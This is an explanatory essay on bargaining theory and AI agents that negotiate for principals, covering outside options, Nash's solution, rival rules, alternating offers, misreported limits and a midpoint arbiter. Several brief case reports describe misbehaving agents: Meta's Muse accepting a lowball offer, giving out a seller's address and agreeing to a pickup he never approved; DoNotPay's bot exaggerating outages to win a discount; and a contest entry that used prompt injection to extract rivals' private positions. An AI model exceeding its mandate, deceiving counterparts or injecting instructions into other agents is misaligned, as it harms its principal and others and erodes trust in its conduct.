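# Bargaining by AI agents for people when outside options are hidden, misreported or manipulated

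## The bargaining problem and the agents who now face it

A bargaining problem arises when two parties could both gain from any of several deals but prefer different ones. Examples include a union and an employer negotiating wages, two states negotiating terms of trade, and the owner of a used car and a buyer negotiating its price. AI agents now do some of this bargaining. These agents are programs, built on large language models like those behind chatbots, that send messages, make offers and accept terms for a person or firm. That person or firm, called the agent's principal, bears the result, for example by paying or receiving the agreed price.

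How well each side does in a negotiation depends largely on what it would get without a deal. A homeowner with three other bids can refuse a low one more easily than a homeowner who must move out on Friday. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) used these fallbacks to derive how the two sides would split the gains from a deal, and he assumed that both sides know the fallbacks and neither can change them. Both assumptions often fail when AI agents haggle with strangers over the internet.

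### One sale and the words for it

A seller has a single item and a standing offer of 60 for it from somebody else. A buyer wants the item and can buy an identical one elsewhere for 100. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off than going elsewhere. At 72, the seller gains 12 over the standing offer and the buyer saves 28. At 90, the seller gains 30 and the buyer saves 10. The two gains add up to 40 at any price. This total is the surplus, the amount the two sides together gain by dealing with each other instead of going elsewhere.

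The standing offer of 60 is the seller's outside option, the best the seller can do elsewhere after walking away. The buyer's outside option is to buy elsewhere for 100. Negotiation teachers call an outside option a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". It determines a side's reservation price, the worst price that side would accept rather than walk away. In this sale the reservation prices are also 60 and 100, but they can differ from the prices available elsewhere. If the seller had to spend 5 on delivery to collect the 60, the seller's reservation price would be 55. If the item were worth only 90 to the buyer, the buyer's outside option would be to go without it, and the buyer's reservation price would be 90.

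*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI negotiators on exercises adapted from business-school courses, defines the "zone of possible agreement" as the deals that both sides prefer to walking away. It excludes deals that leave one side exactly as well off as its outside option. The paper's reason is that a party with nothing to gain may still leave because of the risk, the effort or its reputation. So the zone excludes a price of exactly 60 but includes 61.

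Economists describe what a party wants by its utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the party likes better. Nash derived the scale from choices among gambles. If Mr Smith faces a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac, the utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of the two cars, so his choices among such gambles show how strongly he prefers one car to the other, relative to his other preferences. They don't fix a zero or a unit for the scale, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding one person's utility to another's is therefore not meaningful, and a surplus of 40 makes sense only because both gains are in money. Nash accepted money as a stand-in for utility where, over the amounts at stake, the last dollar matters to a party about as much as the first. That is a fair approximation for a haggle over 40 dollars but a worse one for a year's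 wages.

Two things describe the whole problem, as Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, set it out: the set of payoff pairs that the parties could reach by some agreement, and the single pair they get without one. Say the item is worth 130 to the buyer. A sale at price *p* then gives the seller *p* and the buyer 130 − *p*, and the feasible deals form a straight line on a graph with the seller's payoff along one axis and the buyer's along the other. With no deal, the seller takes the 60 and the buyer pays 100 elsewhere for something worth 130, which leaves a payoff of 30. The pair (60, 30) is the disagreement point. Measured from there, the gains are

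seller: *p* − 60  buyer: 100 − *p*  together: 40

and the 130 has dropped out, as would any other value above 100. So has much else that people bring up when they haggle, such as what the seller originally paid. Nash's solution for this sale is a price of 80, with equal money gains, and it follows from the feasible set and the disagreement point alone.

An outcome is efficient when no alternative would make one party better off without making the other worse off. If price is the only thing to settle, every deal between 60 and 100 is efficient, even a lopsided one at 99, and the surplus is lost only if there is no deal. Efficiency therefore doesn't tell us who should get what. When a deal covers several items, the parties can reach an agreement that is still inefficient. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Jack owns a pen worth 1 to him and 10 to Bill, and Bill owns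 a book worth 2 to him and 4 to Jack. If they agree on some other exchange and each keeps his item, the deal is inefficient, because swapping the book for the pen would add 8 to Bill's utility and 3 to Jack's.

The last term is private information, a fact that one side knows and the other can only guess. The seller knows about the offer of 60. The buyer may suspect that an offer exists, and may even guess its size, but has not seen it. Often one side has more private information than the other. If the 100 is a shop's listed price, the seller can look it up online and get a good idea of the buyer's limit, but the buyer has no similar way to look up an offer that arrived in the seller's inbox.

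### What an agent gets from its principal, and what it sees of the other side

Large buying departments were early users of such agents. Walmart, the shipping group Maersk and the telephone company Vodafone use AI negotiators to make binding deals with more suppliers than a human team could handle, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (27 July 2026). Walmart's agents come from the firm Pactum and negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, write Liang and Xu (2026) in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. They also list FishBargain, an agent that haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese second-hand market Xianyu. In September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for consumers in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists selling a car for more and lowering a bill among its uses. Muse can now telephone businesses for paying subscribers,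 and Meta counts more than 10 million users, Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) reports. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist describes Muse finding a cheaper internet plan, then offering to ring the provider and ask for the "retention team", the staff who try to keep customers from leaving. Since 20 February 2026, eBay has barred AI agents that place orders without human intervention unless they have its permission, according to Maruccia in *eBay bans AI agents from shopping, but hints at future approved bots*.

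Such an agent works from a mandate, meaning the goals, limits and instructions that its principal gives it. The seller in the example might give the mandate "sell for at least 60, try for 90, be friendly". That covers little besides the price, so the agent must guess or ask whether the offer of 60 lapses on Friday, whether the seller would take 58 in cash tonight to be rid of the item, and whether the seller minds a stranger at the door.

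Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers became a system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before any conversation begins. One employee wanted to come across as nice, "not a haggler", while another asked for hard bargaining and low opening bids. After that nobody could step in, either to approve a deal before it closed or to give advice during a bidding war. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic says the set-up does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents, and the snowboard supports that view, because even an exact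 price limit would not have prevented the purchase.

Laboratory studies can give an agent a much fuller brief. In Liang and Xu's bargaining experiments, the prompts specified the payoff formulas, the range of possible demand and the cost of delay. The same study points to a choice that delegation creates, since the principal can write a cost of delay into the prompt that differs from its real one. A firm that needs the goods on Monday may therefore have an agent that bargains as if there were no hurry. A mandate can also depart from the principal's interests by accident.

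Products in daily use sit between these two cases. Muse remembers details its user has mentioned, and Meta says it checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, but it can be unclear what counts as sensitive. Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for 15 Canadian dollars in September 2026. By his account in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, Muse accepted a lowball offer, gave out his address and agreed to an evening pickup he had never approved. The buyer waited from about 9:15 to 9:38 pm and left him a bad rating. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) describes the likely gap in the mandate, which is that a standing message setting allowed Muse to answer buyers, while Robb expected it to ask again before anyone came to the building. The evidence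 is Robb's account and his screenshots, which the Guardian newspaper reviewed, and NDTV Profit notes that they do not explain why the agent acted as it did. Still, the misunderstanding is an ordinary one. Robb has since told Muse to check with him before it agrees to any pickup.

The agent sees even less of the other side. In the exercises of Zhu and colleagues, two negotiators exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds, each with a payoff function and a BATNA that the other cannot see, and if they reach no agreement each receives its BATNA. Each can learn about the other only from its messages and offers. If the buyer's agent bids 72 and the bid is serious, the seller's agent can infer that the buyer would pay at least 72, but not whether the limit is 75 or 100. The buyer's agent can add "this is really the most I can do" whether or not it is true.

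### Hidden, misreported and moved outside options

Nash's assumptions rule out the difficulties this creates. He assumed that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other", and he set the zero of each utility scale at the no-deal outcome, so full knowledge includes how the other values their fallback. He also considered only cases where neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Without these assumptions, three separate things can go wrong.

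A hidden outside option can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides, even if nobody lies. If the seller doesn't disclose its outside option of 60, and the buyer's agent guesses 40 and refuses to go above 55, the deal fails and the two sides lose a surplus of 40. The seller has a sound reason for silence, since a buyer who knows about the 60 can offer 61 and wait. Likewise, a buyer who reveals that it would pay up to 100 invites a demand for 99. Keeping a secret may be harder for an agent than for a person. In a large negotiation contest between AI agents that PYMNTS describes, one entry got opposing agents to reveal their private positions by prompt injection, that is, by planting instructions for the other model inside an ordinary message.

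A party may misreport its outside option. For example, the seller might have an offer of 60 and claim to have one of 90. If the buyer's agent believes the claim, it will think only 10 of the 40 is left to bargain over. People have been bluffing through software for a few years. *This Bot Will Argue With Your Internet Provider For You* (Rella, 2022) describes a prototype from the company DoNotPay that asked the American internet provider Comcast for a lower rate and wrote, "Otherwise I will switch providers immediately." The bill went down by 10 dollars a month. DoNotPay's chief executive, Joshua Browder, said that the bot had exaggerated the customer's outages, much as a customer would. The representative had to take it on trust that the customer had another provider lined up.

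Someone may also change an outside option on purpose. Suppose a buyer with a large following commits to posting a damaging review if the seller refuses to deal. The rival bidder would then pay only 30, so the seller's no-deal payoff falls from 60 to 30. Such a commitment is a threat, an action that a side binds itself to take if there is no deal, chosen to shift the disagreement point in its favour. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) analyses threats of this kind. Changing an outside option can also be innocent, as when the seller looks for a better offer and finds one at 75.

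In the cases of silence and bluff, the seller would still get 60 without a deal and only the buyer's belief is wrong, so a signed copy of the standing offer would correct it. A document would not help after the review, because the seller really would get only 30 without a deal.

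## How the disagreement point sets the split

Nash listed conditions that an agreement between two rational and equally skilled bargainers ought to meet, without modelling how they haggle, and proved that only one agreement meets them all. For the sale, that agreement is a price of 80.

### Nash's conditions and his formula

The agreement must be efficient. It must also be symmetric, meaning that two sides in equivalent positions gain equally. Nash took this condition to express equal bargaining skill. The agreement must not depend on the scale used to measure utility.

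Under the remaining condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing deals the two sides would not have chosen does not change the deal they reach. If the seller and the buyer would settle on 80 with every price open to them, they still settle on 80 when the marketplace caps prices at 85, because the cap removes only prices they would not have chosen. Nash argued that two people who would pick a certain deal from a large set should be willing to agree beforehand to leave some of the other deals out.

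The one deal that meets all the conditions is the feasible deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs of the two sides from the deal, d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs without one, and neither side gets less than its d.

The proof starts with the deal that has the highest product of gains and rescales each side's utility so that this deal gives each side a gain of exactly 1. No other feasible pair of gains can then add up to more than 2, because some gamble between such a pair and (1, 1) would have a higher product, and the bargainers may agree on gambles. All feasible deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which no pair adds up to more than 2. In that set, efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) is still the solution when the extra deals are removed.

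For the sale, the product is (*p* − 60)(100 − *p*). A price of 72 gives 12 × 28 = 336, a price of 90 gives 30 × 10 = 300, and the peak is 400, halfway between the two outside options:

*p* = (60 + 100)/2 = 80

Improving either side's outside option by one unit therefore moves the price half a unit in that side's favor. If the seller finds the rival offer of 75, the price rises to 87.5. The seller would gain by spending anything less than 7.5 to find that offer, even without ever selling to the rival bidder, although the search only moves money from the buyer to the seller. If instead the buyer finds a shop that charges 90, the price falls to 75. The buyer also gains half a unit for each unit the seller's outside option falls, which is the incentive behind the threats in Nash's 1953 theory.

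### When a dollar is not worth the same to both sides

The price moves by half a unit because, for each side in the sale, every extra dollar is worth the same over the whole range. Suppose instead that two people divide $100, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. One is risk-neutral and cares only about the average amount of money. The other's utility is the square root of the dollars received. This person values a certain $25 as much as a coin toss between $100 and nothing, because the square root of 25 is 5 and the average of 10 and 0 is also 5. On a graph of the two utilities, the efficient deals, called the frontier, form a curve instead of a straight line.

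If the risk-neutral side gets *x*, the product is *x* times the square root of 100 − *x*. A small increase in *x* raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/*x* and lowers the second at a proportional rate of 1/(2(100 − *x*)). The product is largest when these rates are equal, at *x* = 2(100 − *x*), which gives the risk-neutral side about 66.7 and the cautious side 33.3. The cautious side settles for less because it is more afraid of ending with nothing. Nash meant this split as what the two should expect from bargaining, which leaves open whether the cautious side deserves less.

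The same outside option also raises the two sides' shares by different amounts. A fallback of 25 raises the risk-neutral side's share from 66.7 to 75, a third of a unit for each unit of fallback. If the cautious side has the fallback instead, its share rises from 33.3 to about 58.9, slightly more than a unit for each unit of fallback, because it no longer risks getting nothing.

The sides can also gain unequally when they have no money to trade. Bill and Jack, for example, barter their possessions, and the product of their gains is highest when Bill gives his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack 5, each on his own scale. If they could also trade money, and each valued it at a constant rate, Nash's solution would give them equal money profits.

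### Two rival rules

Not everyone accepted independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose two sides can each gain 75, or either can gain 100 while the other gains nothing, or they can gamble between these deals. Nash's solution gives each side 75. Now a new deal becomes possible, worth 100 to the first side and 70 to the second. For any given gain to the first side, the second can now get at least as much as before, and often more. Yet Nash's solution moves to the new deal, and the second side's gain drops from 75 to 70.

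In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of four conditions also leads to a single solution. They replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with the requirement that a side should not lose when its possibilities improve in this way. Their solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other got no more than its disagreement payoff, and makes that fraction as large as possible. With the new deal included, each side's maximum is 100 and each gets about 76.9.

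The egalitarian solution gives both sides the same gain over the disagreement point, as large as the feasible deals allow. This requires comparing one person's utility with another's. In the division of 100, equal gains leave the risk-neutral side with about 9.5. Multiplying the cautious side's utility by ten doesn't change that side's preferences, but it raises the risk-neutral side's share to 61.8.

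| Rule | Price in the sale | Price if the marketplace caps it at 85 | Risk-neutral side's share of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 80 | 80 | 66.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 80 | 75.4 | 61.8 |
| Egalitarian | 80 | 80 | 9.5, or 61.8 after rescaling |

In the sale without a cap, all three rules give the same price. Any change in price moves the same amount of gain from one side to the other, and each side could gain at most 40, so equal gains are also equal fractions of the maximum and give the highest product. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) note in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* that every well-known solution of this type coincides when risk-neutral bargainers divide a fixed sum. A principal who worries that the other side is bluffing about its outside option therefore gains nothing by switching rules. If the buyer's agent believes the seller has an outside offer of 90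 when the real offer is 60, all three rules set the price at 95.

Even where the rules give different splits, they respond in the same direction to a change in the disagreement point. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, kept the feasible deals fixed and raised one side's disagreement payoff. That side then gets more under the best-known solutions, which Bossert lists as Nash's, Kalai and Smorodinsky's and the egalitarian one, a property economists call disagreement point monotonicity. Thomson also examined a stronger requirement, that nobody else should gain from the change, and found that the solutions often fail it. This failure matters only with three or more parties, because when two parties reach an efficient deal, one side's gain is the other's loss.

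Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, connect the property to the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*, in which Fisher and Ury wrote, "The better your BATNA, the greater your power". They add that this is true only in a weak sense, because a better outside option never weakens its holder but sometimes makes no difference. Working out when it makes a difference requires a model of the bargaining process, which Nash left out.

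### Taking turns to make offers

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a form of haggling in which two sides divide a pie of size 100. One side proposes a division. The other accepts, or refuses and makes a counter-offer in the next round, and this can continue indefinitely. The only disadvantage of continuing is delay, since a share received one round later is worth a fraction δ of the same share now.

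Suppose both sides discount by the same δ, and call the proposer's fraction of the pie *x*. A side that refuses becomes the next proposer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth δ*x* now. The proposer has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more, so

1 − *x* = δ*x*, and therefore *x* = 1/(1 + δ)

When δ is 0.9, the side that makes the opening offer gets 52.6 and the other gets 47.4. When δ is 0.99, they get 50.25 and 49.75. Rubinstein proved that, for each δ, immediate agreement on this split is the only outcome in which neither side relies on a threat it would not carry out. A vow never to accept less than 90 doesn't work, because a side that made it would still do better by taking a decent offer than by waiting.

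A side gets a larger share if it is more patient. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey of this work by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), gives the division when rounds are very short: each side's share is proportional to the other side's discount rate. If one side's discount rate is 1 per cent a day and the other's is 3 per cent, and they exchange offers within minutes, the more patient side gets 75 of the 100. This is Nash's formula with unequal weights on the two gains.

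If the sides are equally patient, their weights are equal and the result is Nash's solution. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved this for two versions of the game as the pressure to settle becomes very small. In one version the sides settle because they dislike waiting, and in the other because each refusal carries a small risk that the talks will collapse. The two versions have different disagreement points, so a modeller has to choose the right one.

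### Which fallback counts

Suppose the item is again worth 130 to the buyer and the seller has no use for it. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues distinguish several ways the two can fail to agree.

Something outside the buyer's and seller's control may end the talks. For instance, the marketplace may close the conversation, leaving the seller to sell to the rival bidder for 60 and the buyer to buy elsewhere for 100. If they settle because of this risk, the disagreement point is the pair of payoffs they would get after a breakdown, (60, 30), and the price is 80.

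They may also haggle forever, in which case the seller keeps a useless item, the buyer goes without, and both get nothing. If they settle to avoid delay, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and they split the whole 130 equally at a price of 65. The price now depends heavily on the buyer's valuation, which cancelled out when the disagreement point was (60, 30).

When both delay and breakdown matter, the disagreement point lies between (0, 0) and (60, 30). If the breakdown rate is three times each side's discount rate, the point is three-quarters of the way to (60, 30), and the price is 76.25.

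Either side may also leave. In the version where delay drives the settlement, the seller can walk away at any time and collect the 60, but gets 65 by staying, so the buyer can ignore the threat to leave. The buyer's option of paying 100 elsewhere is an even weaker threat, because the buyer pays only 65 by staying. Under what economists call the outside option principle, an option to leave affects the split only if it is worth more than what its holder would get anyway. If it is, the holder gets the value of the option and the other side keeps the rest. If the seller's rival offer rises from 60 to 64, the price stays at 65, and if it rises to 75, the price becomes 75.

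If two sides are dividing a pie of 100 and only one has an outside option, the split depends on how that option is treated. If the option is the disagreement point, its holder gets the value of the option plus half of what remains, a rule called "split the difference".

| Outside option | Holder's share if it splits the difference | Holder's share under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
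| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 |

Under split-the-difference, each extra unit of outside option raises a bargainer's share by half a unit. Under the outside option principle, it adds nothing up to 50 and a full unit beyond that. If a bargainer with no outside option claims one worth 30 and the opponent believes it, the bargainer gains 15 under split-the-difference and nothing under the principle.

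The principle depends on when each side can leave. It comes from a game in which a side can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it at the table. If a side can also leave right after its own offer is refused, as over the telephone, it can present that offer as final. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues reports that the game then has several equilibria, and the other side believes the ultimatum in only some of them. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compared the two arrangements in the laboratory. In theory, the side that makes the opening offer has far more power when it too can leave after its offer is refused. Sloof's results supported this prediction once he allowed for a sizeable minority of subjects who disliked unequal outcomes.

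*Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (2026), a paper in the Review of Economic Studies, narrows the principle further. It analyses a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. If one buyer values the item at 130 and the other at 60, the principle gives a price of 65, half of 130. This is the price when the players ignore past events that don't affect the choices now open to them. But if a player's behaviour may depend on how earlier talks went, any price from 65 to 130 is possible, and the seller may trade late or with the buyer who values the item less. The paper restores the principle by ruling out some odd behaviour, such as a seller approaching one buyer in the hope that the talks will fail.

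A platform's rules help determine how much an outside option is worth to an AI agent in bargaining. In the exercises of Zhu and colleagues, both sides receive their BATNAs if the rounds run out without a deal, so their BATNAs are the disagreement point. An agent haggling on an open marketplace with no deadline can choose when to stop. This is closer to the conditions of the outside option principle, unless the agent's rival offer is likely to lapse during the talks.

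### What people do in the laboratory

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) had subjects bargain by alternating offers with an option to leave. The outside option principle predicted their deals better than the usual practice of treating that option as the disagreement point.

Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, repeated the test with more extreme outside options. Only the side responding to an offer could leave, and the proposer then got nothing. Some subjects received their options at random and others earned them in a contest of effort. In both groups, an option changed the division of the pie only when it was worth more than its holder could expect from staying. But proposers who had earned a larger contribution to the pie took a larger share of it, even though the contribution had no value outside the deal and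 standard theory treats it as irrelevant.

Paying both sides their fallbacks whenever talks fail is different from letting one side leave with an outside option. Brekke and colleagues give the example of a pie of 80 with a fallback of 20 for each side. If both fallbacks are paid, the two sides bargain over the remaining 40. If one side leaves with an outside option of 20, the other gets nothing and the remaining 60 is lost.

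The half-unit rule applies to the design with two fallbacks. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) measured how closely people follow it in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* Subjects met changing opponents and knew the size of the pie and both fallbacks, which the experimenters drew at random each round from 5 to 45 per cent of the pie. In one format, each side made a single demand at the same time, and both got their fallbacks if the demands added up to more than the pie. In the other, they exchanged proposals freely until time ran out.

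Subjects responded about half as much as theory predicts. Each extra unit of fallback raised its holder's payoff by about 0.2 units with single demands and about 0.3 in free bargaining, compared with the predicted 0.5. At 0.3, finding the rival offer of 75 would raise the price in the sale by 4.5 instead of 7.5. The shortfall persisted from early to late rounds and at moderately higher stakes. Anbarci and Feltovich showed that an ordinary dislike of risk can't explain the shortfall, but a simple model in which people also care about the other side's payoff can.

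In their 2017 experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich looked for the conditions under which people use their full bargaining strength. The 176 subjects at the University of Aberdeen bargained over 10 pounds, after earning their fallbacks by encoding strings of letters as numbers at 15 pence a string. In about a quarter of the pairs, one side's fallback exceeded half the pie, so that side would have earned less from an equal split than from its fallback. Anbarci and Feltovich added the effects of a side's own fallback and its opponent's, which in theory should sum to 1. Among pairs that agreed, when neither fallback exceeded half the pie, the sum was 0.25 with single demands and 0.68 in free bargaining. When one did, the sum was 0.72 with single demands and 0.87 in free bargaining. Only the 0.87 is statistically compatible with 1.

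Anbarci and Feltovich attribute the pattern to the pull of the equal split. When neither side's fallback exceeded half the pie, 54 per cent of agreements were exactly equal if each side made a single demand, and 42 per cent were in free bargaining. When one side's fallback exceeded half, the figures were 5 and 8 per cent. The pull was stronger in a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, which they discuss, where people bargaining face to face often accepted half the pie even when their fallback was worth about 80 per cent of it.

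Full knowledge of the fallbacks did not guarantee a deal either. In the 2017 experiment, the two fallbacks always added up to less than the whole pie, so every pair could gain from a deal. Even so, 38 per cent of the pairs making single demands and 20 per cent of those bargaining freely failed to agree.

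## What happens when each side reports its own outside option

A program that applies Nash's solution needs both outside options as inputs, and the easiest way to get them is to ask. Suppose the seller and the buyer each send a neutral program a sealed report of their limit. If the buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's, the sale goes ahead at the midpoint,

price = (seller's report + buyer's report)/2

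and otherwise there is no deal. Honest reports of 60 and 100 give the Nash price of 80. But the program can't check the reports. If the seller reports 80 and the buyer is honest, the price is 90, and the seller gains 30 instead of 20. Each extra unit in the seller's report adds half a unit to the price, until the report passes the buyer's. The buyer can do the same in the other direction, since a report of 80 against an honest seller brings the price down to 70. Economists call a rule incentive compatible if each side does best by reporting truthfully, and the midpoint rule is not.

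If both sides exaggerate, they can miss a deal that would benefit both. For example, if the seller reports 85 and the buyer 75, the program finds no possible deal, and the two lose a surplus of 40. Exaggerating is therefore risky, because a side gains half a unit for each unit it exaggerates if the deal still goes through, but loses its whole gain from the deal if it doesn't.

If the two sides knew each other's limits, the bet would be safer, but the rule would not determine a price. If each side expects the other to report 90, each does best by reporting 90 too, and the same holds for every price from 60 to 100. The two sides can also get stuck without a deal. If the seller reports 120 and the buyer 40, neither can gain by changing only its own report. Changing the formula doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* (Barzanti and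 Mastroleo, 2018) covers a broad class of two-party methods that always pick an efficient deal, including Nash's, and proves that under each of them a party that knows the other's preferences can gain by misstating its own.

### A working arbiter for AI agents

*A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), from the information-technology company Cognizant, describes a demonstration system that uses this midpoint rule. Babak Hodjat, Cognizant's chief AI officer, built it because he does not trust language models to negotiate binding prices. The models search for products and consult each other, while ordinary code sets the price. The buyer's side records what it wants and a private spending ceiling, and each seller's software submits a private floor. No language model chooses either number. The arbiter takes the midpoint between the seller's floor and either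 the buyer's ceiling or the seller's catalogue price, whichever is lower, and rounds it down to a whole cent. The consumer must approve an offer before any money moves.

In Hodjat's example, a travel package has a catalogue price of 1,050 dollars, the seller's floor is 910 and the buyer's ceiling is 1,000. They agree on a price of 955, and each side gains 45. If the buyer's ceiling were 900, there would be no agreement.

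If the seller's software submits 980 instead of 910, the price becomes 990 and the seller gains 80. Submitting 1,000 gives the seller the whole surplus of 90, but submitting 1,001 leaves it with nothing. A buyer who enters a ceiling of 920 pays 915 and gains 85. If both sides misreport in this way, the sale fails because 920 is below 980. The seller also chooses the catalogue price. When the buyer is willing to pay 1,200, the arbiter uses 1,050 and sets a price of 980, but the price would have been 1,055 if the seller had listed the package at 1,200.

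Cognizant acknowledges that nothing in the system stops either party from misreporting its limit. The ban on models filling in the numbers is meant to keep agents from being too kind to each other. The person who types in the ceiling and the firm that configures the floor still have the same reason to misreport them in their own favor. Competition restrains the sellers somewhat. In the demonstration, three travel sites bid for the same trip, so a site that adds 10 to its floor raises its price by 5 and may lose the customer to a rival.

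Either side can also work out the other's report from the price, a risk Cognizant acknowledges too. A buyer who entered 1,000 and sees an offer of 955 can calculate that the seller's floor was 2 × 955 − 1,000 = 910. Unless the arbiter limits repeat requests, that buyer can decline, start again with a ceiling of 910 and get the package at that floor.

### How much to exaggerate

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how far a party should shade its report if it can only guess the other's limit. In the simplest case, the seller's limit *c* and the buyer's limit *v* are each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, a scale that can stand for any range of prices, and each side knows only its own limit. An equilibrium is a pair of rules, one for turning *v* into a bid and one for turning *c* into an ask, each of which is the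 best response to the other.

Suppose the seller's asks are spread evenly from some lowest ask *A* upwards, and the buyer considers raising a bid *b* by a tiny amount. The raise wins over sellers whose asks were just above *b*, and each of those deals is worth *v* − *b* to the buyer. It also raises the price, by half as much as the bid, on every deal the buyer would have made anyway, which means all those with asks between *A* and *b*. At the best bid the two effects cancel:

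*v* − *b* = (*b* − *A*)/2, so *b* = (2*v* + *A*)/3

The seller faces the same trade-off in reverse. If *B* is the buyer's highest bid, the best ask is (2*c* + *B*)/3. The lowest ask comes from a seller with a limit of 0, so *A* = *B*/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a limit of 1, so *B* = (2 + *A*)/3. These two equations give *A* = 1/4 and *B* = 3/4, and therefore

buyer's bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12  seller's ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4

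The bid reaches the ask only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. Deals with a smaller surplus fail, although both sides would have gained.

In the sale, suppose each side believes the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 130. The seller with a limit of 60 then asks 75, the buyer with a limit of 100 bids 85, and the price is still 80. If the seller's rival offer had been 80, the seller would have asked about 88, more than the buyer's bid of 85, and the two would have lost a deal worth 20.

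If both sides reported honestly, their combined gain would average 1/6 over all possible pairs of limits, counting pairs that should not trade as zero. In the equilibrium it averages 9/64, about 84 per cent of that. Half of all pairs could gain from trading, but only 9 in 32 trade, so about 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals fail. The loss in value is smaller because the failed deals are the ones with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no voluntary rule does better on average in this case without an outside subsidy.

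Both sides would be better off if both were honest, but a side can gain by misreporting when the other is honest. The table gives each side's average gain when limits vary across a 100-dollar range.

| How the two sides report | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both honestly | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Seller honestly, buyer with the best response to honesty | 11.1 | 3.7 |
| Each with the best response to an honest opponent | 4.2 | 4.2 |
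| Both as in the equilibrium | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The third row may be the most likely result when people meet the rule for the first time. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, argues from experiments that people new to a game often start with a naive assumption about the opponent, such as that they pick a number at random. In this game honest reports look the same as random ones, so the best response to either is the same. The buyer bids 2*v*/3 and the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/3. Two such traders make a deal only if the surplus is at least 1/2, which happens in one of eight encounters, and they lose half of the possible gains. People who think one step further and expect an opponent this aggressive shade their reports less than equilibrium traders do, and Crawford shows that two of them do better than the equilibrium pair.

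This equilibrium is not the only one. Suppose every buyer with a limit of at least 1/2 bids exactly 1/2, every seller with a limit of at most 1/2 asks exactly 1/2, and the rest make reports too extreme to trade. Nobody can gain by deviating, and the two sides get 75 per cent of the possible gains. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight laboratory experiments designed with these multiple equilibria in mind. On the whole, subjects captured a large part of the gains and behaved roughly as the linear equilibrium predicts. In *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), individual bids and asks over 50 rounds also agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution. Someone selling one sofa gets much less practice of this kind than a supermarket's purchasing agent.

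### Misreporting preferences

In the sale, each side's limit is the only private fact that matters, because every dollar is worth the same to both. When attitudes to risk also matter, a party can report its fallback truthfully but lie about its preferences. In the earlier division of 100 dollars between a cautious side and a risk-neutral one, Nash's solution gives the cautious side 33.3 dollars if it reports its preferences truthfully and 50 dollars if it claims to be risk-neutral too.

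If one side reports a utility of the form *x* to the power *r* and the other reports *x* to the power *s*, Nash's solution gives the first side a fraction *r*/(*r* + *s*) of the money. An exponent of 1 means the person is risk-neutral, and a smaller one means they are more cautious. A higher *r* increases the first side's fraction whatever the other side reports. If the rule accepts no claim to enjoy risk, both sides report 1 and each gets 50. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, established for a single good that each side does best to claim the least risk-averse preferences the rule allows, and that the outcome is an equal division.

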